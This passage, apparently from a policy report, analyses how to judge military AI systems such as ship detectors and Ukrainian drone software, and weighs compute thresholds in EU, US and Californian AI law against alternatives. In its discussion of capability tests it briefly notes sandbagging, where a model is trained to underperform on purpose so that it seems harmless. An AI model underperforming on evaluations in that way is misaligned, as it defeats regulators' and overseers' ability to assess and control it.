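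Every generated picture was also taken around the ship, whereas a patrol over open sea would produce mostly empty ones. Suppose 1 picture in 100,000 shows a destroyer and the detector raises a false alarm on 1 empty picture in 1,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each destroyer photographed. Precision would fall from 0.87 to about 0.01 at best, even if the detector worked as well on each picture as it did in the test.

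### Small models in Ukraine

Gupta and Reddie's other example is Ukraine's use of models with millions of parameters on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which they say have about a fourteenth of the power of a leading data-centre chip. They cite *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The report draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the systems they describe.

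According to the CSIS report, Avengers, a team at Ukraine's defence ministry, found that small models, each specialised in one type of footage, were much more accurate on drone video than a single comprehensive model. CSIS gives no scores or parameter counts for these models and doesn't say how the comprehensive one was trained. The comparison supports specialisation, but it doesn't show how much compute the small models saved or how often they miss a vehicle.

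Avengers also analyses footage that drones send back, so its models don't need to fit on a drone. CSIS mentions the Jetson Orin in connection with Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by Quantum Systems. Ukraine had more than 500 Vector systems, but their target-recognition software was still under development. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

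According to the report, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. These figures measure how well the software steers a drone over the last stretch after an operator has confirmed the target, so they are not evidence that the software can tell a tank from a tractor. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly describes target recognition in Ukraine as one of several narrow functions, and says that nobody has fielded a system that performs all of them on board.

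### Scaling with satellite pictures

Researchers have also built much larger models for overhead images, hoping to adapt each one to many tasks. If these models followed scaling laws as language models do, a developer could at least forecast their loss. Whether they do is still an open question, according to the 2026 review *Foundation Models in Remote Sensing*. The review also reports that in many cases a model pretrained on satellite images does no better than one pretrained on other images or one that starts from random parameters.

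The most direct test comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government. For *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) assembled over a million full satellite images, more than 10^15 pixels in all. They trained models with 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters on the same data for the same number of steps. The largest model needed roughly twenty times as much compute as the smallest, but their losses hardly differed.

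That result suggests that data was the limit, though the experiment could not prove it. Wickrema and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed budget may have left the larger models undertrained, as DeepMind's Gopher was.

In a second experiment, they trained the 1.8-billion-parameter model on six amounts of data. The model learned to rebuild hidden parts of each picture, and the loss measured how well it did so. Three of the six runs got stuck at a high loss. With those left out, the loss fell in proportion to

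1/N^0.03

where N is the number of images. Ten times as many images would lower the loss by about 7 percent. Hestness and colleagues had found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 for data in other fields, so this curve is unusually flat. Part of the flatness may come from the fit, which did not separate the avoidable loss from the floor.

Wickrema and colleagues removed three of the six runs after seeing the results. The fit accounted for 94 percent of the variation in loss among the remaining three, but only 18 percent among all six. A straight line usually fits three points well. They also give the largest dataset in the fit as 100,000 images in one place and a million in another. Their advice to collect more varied images before building larger models is sensible, but the exponent is too unreliable for forecasting a much larger run.

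Evidence from other studies is mixed. Wickrema and colleagues write that earlier work by Cha, Seo and Lee found similar accuracy at every model size from 86 million to 2 billion parameters, probably because the amount of data stayed at a million examples, but Cha, Seo and Lee themselves reported that accuracy improved with size. SatlasPretrain, a labelled 2023 dataset with 10^13 pixels, improved results on several tasks, including finding objects and spotting changes between pictures. DINOv3, a 2025 family of models, did well on satellite tasks, but its model size and data increased together, so the results cannot show which mattered more.

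The MITRE experiments measured only loss. A model's loss could fall because it got better at reconstructing images of fields and forests, which fill most satellite pictures, even if it got no better at finding a vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels.

### What an average hides

YOLOv8x scores 53.9 overall on COCO, but 35.7 on small objects and 70.7 on large ones. Objects in images from a high-altitude drone are mostly small. An average score can also hide differences in performance across weather, sensors, locations and camouflage, because it depends on how many test images come from each condition.

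In the following invented example, the test set has nine clear pictures for every foggy one. Each picture shows one vehicle, and the percentages are the share of vehicles found.

| System | Clear | Fog | Average on the test set | Average in a month with half fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 88% | 70% | 86.2% | 79.0% |

A wins the test by 2.3 points and does 16.5 points worse in the foggy month. Neither system has changed.

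The evidence from Ukraine on how image recognition performs in combat is mostly descriptive. CSIS reports that automatic recognition works well in controlled settings but worse in war. Fog, rain, snow and darkness weaken ordinary and infrared cameras, and dense streets confuse both software and trained operators. Recognition works at about 1 kilometre on average in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions, but it is hard to judge reliability from these distances without miss rates.

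The report says that AI software counters decoys and camouflage, but also that they confuse recognition algorithms as well as people. These claims are hard to reconcile, though each may be true of different decoys. Developers have to keep retraining their models, which suggests that any advantage is temporary.

The Avengers team trained some of its early models on footage from fixed cameras beside main roads. These models became less useful when Russian forces left northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped moving freely along such roads in most areas. The team had to work with drone footage instead, in which the angles, resolution and size of objects varied.

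Avengers later built a test set that does not overlap with its training data. For one type of tank, the set might include images with different colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone nets. This is much closer to the trial an evaluator needs, provided the team reports results for each condition separately. Each condition also needs enough independent trials, because testing on 3,000 clear pictures cannot establish an upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

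The accuracy of the labels used to judge a model can also vary by location. MITRE generated its labels automatically from OpenStreetMap, a public map that is sparse in some rural areas and may be older or newer than the image. A model tested against such labels would be penalized for correctly detecting a building missing from the map. A lower score in rural areas could therefore reflect poorer performance by the model, a worse map or both.

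### Where large models may help

An ordinary detector recognises only the kinds of object labelled in its training data, and a ministry may have very few pictures of a rare vehicle. Vision-language models, which are trained on both pictures and text, can search for an object from a written description. Their broad training should help most when labels are scarce, as it did when Hernandez and colleagues took language models trained on English and trained them further on Python. A large model can also run on a server and check footage after a flight, although Avengers' colleagues reserve this for the most difficult footage because it takes so much computation.

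A small detector can benefit from a large model too. DINOv3's general version was trained on 1.7 billion images. In *Real-Time Object Detection Meets DINOv3*, a detector that uses DINOv3's features scored 57.8 on COCO, while its predecessor scored 56.5 with slightly more parameters and operations. The gain is modest, COCO has plenty of labels, and DINOv3 is not a vision-language model, so the result only indirectly supports using large models to detect rare objects. To test this directly, an evaluator could give both kinds of system the same ten labelled images of an unfamiliar vehicle and compare their detections in new footage, some of it without the vehicle.

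If the detector built on the large model performs better, its own training compute will still look tiny, because the figure would leave out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. The same is true of the distilled Qwen3 models.

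## Using compute as a legal threshold

The evaluator wants to know whether one system is fit for one job, whereas lawmakers have used compute to decide which developers must report on their models, test them or protect them from theft. These duties apply to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The evaluator's model was trained with 10^25 FLOP, which is exactly the European Union's threshold.

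### What compute stands for in each law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first threshold in October 2023. Developers had to notify the US government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected its parameters from theft and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. Gupta and Reddie point out that the order's stated concerns were cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, but its reporting requirements depended on compute, an input to training. The order therefore used compute as a proxy for serious risk to national security. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

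Five days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended export controls from chips to the parameters of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The framework used compute to identify models with enough strategic value to be worth keeping from rivals. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could bargain away the threshold because nobody had specified the harm it was meant to prevent. The decision to rescind the framework is weak evidence against using compute in particular, since new administrations often drop their predecessors' rules.

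The EU's AI Act treats compute as evidence of general ability. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold, for example because the model has many users.

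The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning that raised a Qwen3 model's score on cyber tasks by 9 points used less than a fifty-thousandth of the original compute, so it would fall far below that threshold.

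California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold in 2024 but signed another, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act largely follows the same approach.

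| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What compute stands for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Serious risk to national security | Revoked |
| AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | A model worth keeping from rivals | Withdrawn |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Ability equal to the most advanced models | In force |
| Commission guidelines | 10^23 | A general-purpose model | In use |
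| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | A model that might cause a catastrophe | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | A model that might cause a catastrophe | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules treats compute as evidence that a model does a particular job well. The AI Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the ministry's alert system even if its compute threshold were much lower.

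### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as an easy way to choose which models deserve closer attention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, including Heim, makes much the same case from a legal point of view. Their most persuasive argument is that before a large run starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will take, because the developer has to reserve chips and money in advance. A thief could copy the parameters during training, so a duty to protect them has to apply before test results are available.

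Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024 and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. A threshold at either level spares most universities and small companies. But the amount of compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold spares fewer of them over time. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $7 million after seven years.

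Regulators can check a compute figure without seeing a developer's data or design. Cloud companies already record how long each customer uses their chips, because they charge for it. A benchmark score is harder to verify, since the regulator may have to repeat the test.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to require stronger evidence for heavier duties. Because compute is a crude measure of risk, crossing the threshold should mainly lead to notification and testing, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly carries out a full assessment of a pollutant's risk to wildlife only if the pollutant exceeds a set concentration.

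Pistillo and colleagues suggest that courts might also treat high compute as one sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. This seems reasonable when the harm follows from a model's broad ability, but less convincing when it follows from a specific failure, because compute is a poor predictor of how well a model does on any one task.

### What goes into the count

Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which operations are counted. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining, because the established scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent. The AI Act's introductory text also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning and synthetic data. The model falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP under Heim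 and Koessler's method but exceeds it under the EU's method, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

Heim and Koessler made their recommendation before "reasoning" models appeared. Developers now use far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the EU's wider count probably reflects a model's ability better, although outsiders will find that count harder to check.

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists other gaps in the rules of that time. The rules did not specify how to count mixture-of-experts models, and a regulator who counted the idle parameters of Qwen3's 30-billion-parameter model would overstate its compute ninefold. It was also unclear whether a system built from several models should count as one, so a developer might train several models just below the threshold and combine their answers. Under the US order, the developer of a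 biological model could have escaped the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold is still hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. But a developer can also change methods. For example, distillation, which trains a model on data generated by a "teacher" model, can raise the trained model's scores with very little extra compute. Even the EU's wider count would add only the compute used to generate that data, not the compute used to train the teacher.

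Regulators also can't rely on outside estimates when a model is close to the threshold, because even Epoch AI's best estimates can be off by a factor of 3. They need records from the developer or the cloud company.

### The case against

Hooker objects that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but these problems also appear in models far below either threshold. Nor can anyone tell from training compute whether a model has had safety training.

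Her main argument is that a fixed limit works only when the thing it measures has a stable relationship to the harm. A limit on drivers' blood alcohol can stay the same for decades because alcohol affects drivers in much the same way each year. AI developers, by contrast, keep getting more from the same compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. (Developers can train towards a leaderboard, so some of that gain may not be real.)

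This argument works better against a permanent number than against compute itself, since compute correlates fairly well with average ability at any one time. Both the EU and the Biden administration let officials change their thresholds, but it is hard to know which way to move them. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer in 2026 needs only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match a model that took 10^25 in 2023. Lowering the threshold to that level would keep models of the same ability covered. But Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP by mid-2024, so regulators would soon have hundreds of models to oversee, many from small companies. Raising the threshold would reduce that work but exempt more capable models.

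Khlaaf and colleagues go further and write that thresholds "falsely correlate" compute with capability. That is too strong for averages over many models, because researchers have measured the correlation there. Their more specific objections are about military use. In 2024 they argued that the US order effectively exempted the military's existing use of commercial models from reporting, because almost no model had reached 10^26 operations. That argument is weaker now, because GPT-4.5 used about 2 × 10^26 operations if it achieved the tenfold jump its team was aiming for.

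Khlaaf and colleagues' objection about surveillance and targeting has held up better. Armed forces can build narrow systems, such as small image detectors, that use very little compute. Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that the personal data in commercial models could help a military identify and track people. The amount of compute does not show whether a model's training data included names, faces or addresses.

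Gupta and Reddie would replace compute with a test of intent and demonstrated capability. By their definition, an AI system is weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict. A system also counts if it could immediately do either, whatever its developer intended, or if it substantially helps with either. A crop-monitoring model that would need extensive retraining to find military targets does not count.

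The definition is closer to what a security official cares about, but it is much harder to apply. Intent is difficult to establish, as even Gupta and Reddie's team could not tell who had collected the Zhousidun ship pictures. "Immediately" and "decisive" would also need numerical definitions. The detector trained on those pictures, for example, can do some targeting, but hardly enough to win a battle.

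### False positives and false negatives

A compute threshold classifies models into two groups. A false positive is a model above the threshold that lacks the property the law is meant to identify, and a false negative is a model below it that has the property. No one can count these errors without first defining the property.

The table uses the EU's 10^25 threshold only to sort systems from earlier sections, for two possible targets, regardless of whether the AI Act covers each system.

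| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Target: ability equal to the most advanced models | Target: usable in a serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | True positive | Probably a false positive |
| GPT-4 in 2026 | About 2 × 10^25 | False positive | Probably a false positive |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed, almost certainly above 10^25 | True positive | True positive |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned for cyber tasks | 3 × 10^24 | True negative | Uncertain |
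| Detector trained on the Zhousidun pictures | About 3 × 10^19 | True negative | Probably a true negative |
| Ukraine's drone guidance software | Unpublished, almost certainly far below 10^25 | True negative | False negative |

As a test of general ability, the threshold does well on this short list. Its one error is GPT-4, which was among the best models in 2023 but no longer is. As a test of fitness for use in an attack, it misses Ukraine's drone guidance software. These six systems only illustrate the method, because they are not a random sample and several of the judgements are debatable.

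It may be correct for a compute threshold to exclude the Zhousidun detector, which performed poorly in tests. But a navy with better images could probably train a better detector with about the same compute, and excluding that detector would be a false negative.

Gupta and Reddie write that the AI applications with the greatest consequences for war are small, task-specific systems instead of frontier language models. That may be true of finding targets, but cyber attacks complicate their case. OpenAI's newest and most advanced models succeeded in AISI's hardest simulated network, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A threshold for large models would therefore cover some of the most capable systems for cyber attacks but almost none of those for finding targets.

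Supporters can fairly reply that lawmakers wrote the EU threshold for general-purpose models and that weapons law should deal with drones. Heim and Koessler say that other rules must cover dangerous models trained with little compute. This argument is weaker for the US order and the Diffusion Framework, whose purpose was national security. An official who treats 10^26 operations as the point where military danger begins will miss much of that danger, because it comes from models trained with less compute.

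Using compute only as a first filter addresses complaints about false positives but not about false negatives, because later evaluations can correct only the false positives. In an invented example, developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 20 of them have the ability that worries the regulator. A threshold flags 50 models, including 16 of the 20. The regulator evaluates the other 34 flagged models unnecessarily, but can then release their developers from further duties. It never evaluates the 4 dangerous models that the threshold missed.

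Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, but catching detectors would require a threshold of around 10^19 FLOP, which would also cover student projects and nearly every commercial model. A lower threshold for a single field can also fail. By 2024 one protein model had exceeded the US order's biological threshold sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly more dangerous than earlier ones.

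### Alternatives to compute

The main alternatives measure something closer to the harm or look at the developer instead of the model.

| Trigger | Cost to the regulator | When it is known | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Before training | Leave stages out of the count, use distillation or combine smaller models |
| Capability tests | High to design, lower to run | Mostly after training | Choose easy tests or make the model underperform |
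| Live benchmarks | Very high, because testers must keep renewing them | Once a system exists | Keep the system away from the testers |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Low | Before training | Train through a smaller company |

Capability tests give much better evidence about danger than compute does. Running them can cost little compared with training. At $429 for a typical successful run, ten attempts by GPT-6 Astra at AISI's hardest network would cost about $4,300. Most of the expense is hiring experts to build the tests and replace them when they become too easy for new models. The tests also depend on the developer's honesty. A developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and the model might pass as harmless. Failing a test also never proves that a model lacks an ability.

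Gupta and Reddie propose live benchmarks, which testers would keep updating as methods improve. CAISI would design them and run them on secure government computers. A chemistry benchmark, for example, would test whether a model can work out a usable way to make a poison, because a model can describe a nerve agent correctly without being able to help anyone produce it. Companies that wanted to export a new chip would have to lend it to the testers, who would check whether it made dangerous tasks easier.

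Their proposal would keep compute thresholds but base them on test results. If researchers found that a dangerous task could be done on ordinary chips, the Commerce Department would have to revise its limits. Heim and Koessler also want capability tests, after the compute filter, so the two sides are closer than their language suggests. They still disagree about where to start. Live benchmarks could reveal that small systems are dangerous, but testers have to find those systems first. Researchers can build examples from public data, as Gupta's team did with the ship pictures, but a foreign navy will not submit its detector for testing.

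Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with test results. This would guarantee a steady workload and keep the threshold from becoming obsolete. But a model could drop out of the top group because other models ranked higher, even though it was no safer than before. Developers could also shift the cut-off by releasing many trivial models, unless regulators decided which models counted.

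Another suggestion is to set the threshold in effective compute, which would account for improvements in methods without repeated updates. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now because researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and published estimates of this progress still differ widely.

Khlaaf and colleagues suggest restricting exports of data that supports surveillance and targeting, and say it may be necessary to keep personal data out of commercial models altogether. These controls address a risk that compute can't measure, but they would do less about systems built from public material, such as the Zhousidun detector.

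A trigger based on the developer is probably the most useful addition to compute. A large company's revenue is easy to check, is known before training starts and doesn't fall when engineers find a more efficient method. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many tasks, so a rule based only on compute could have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. A rule covering all of OpenAI's leading models would have included both. A revenue trigger would still miss a small company with an unusually dangerous model, and a state laboratory has no revenue to report. California's law imposes its heaviest duties only on developers that have both high revenue and a model above 10^26 operations. This keeps the burden on small developers low, but a model escapes those duties if either condition is unmet. A law that applied when a developer met either condition would miss fewer models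 but require more evaluations.
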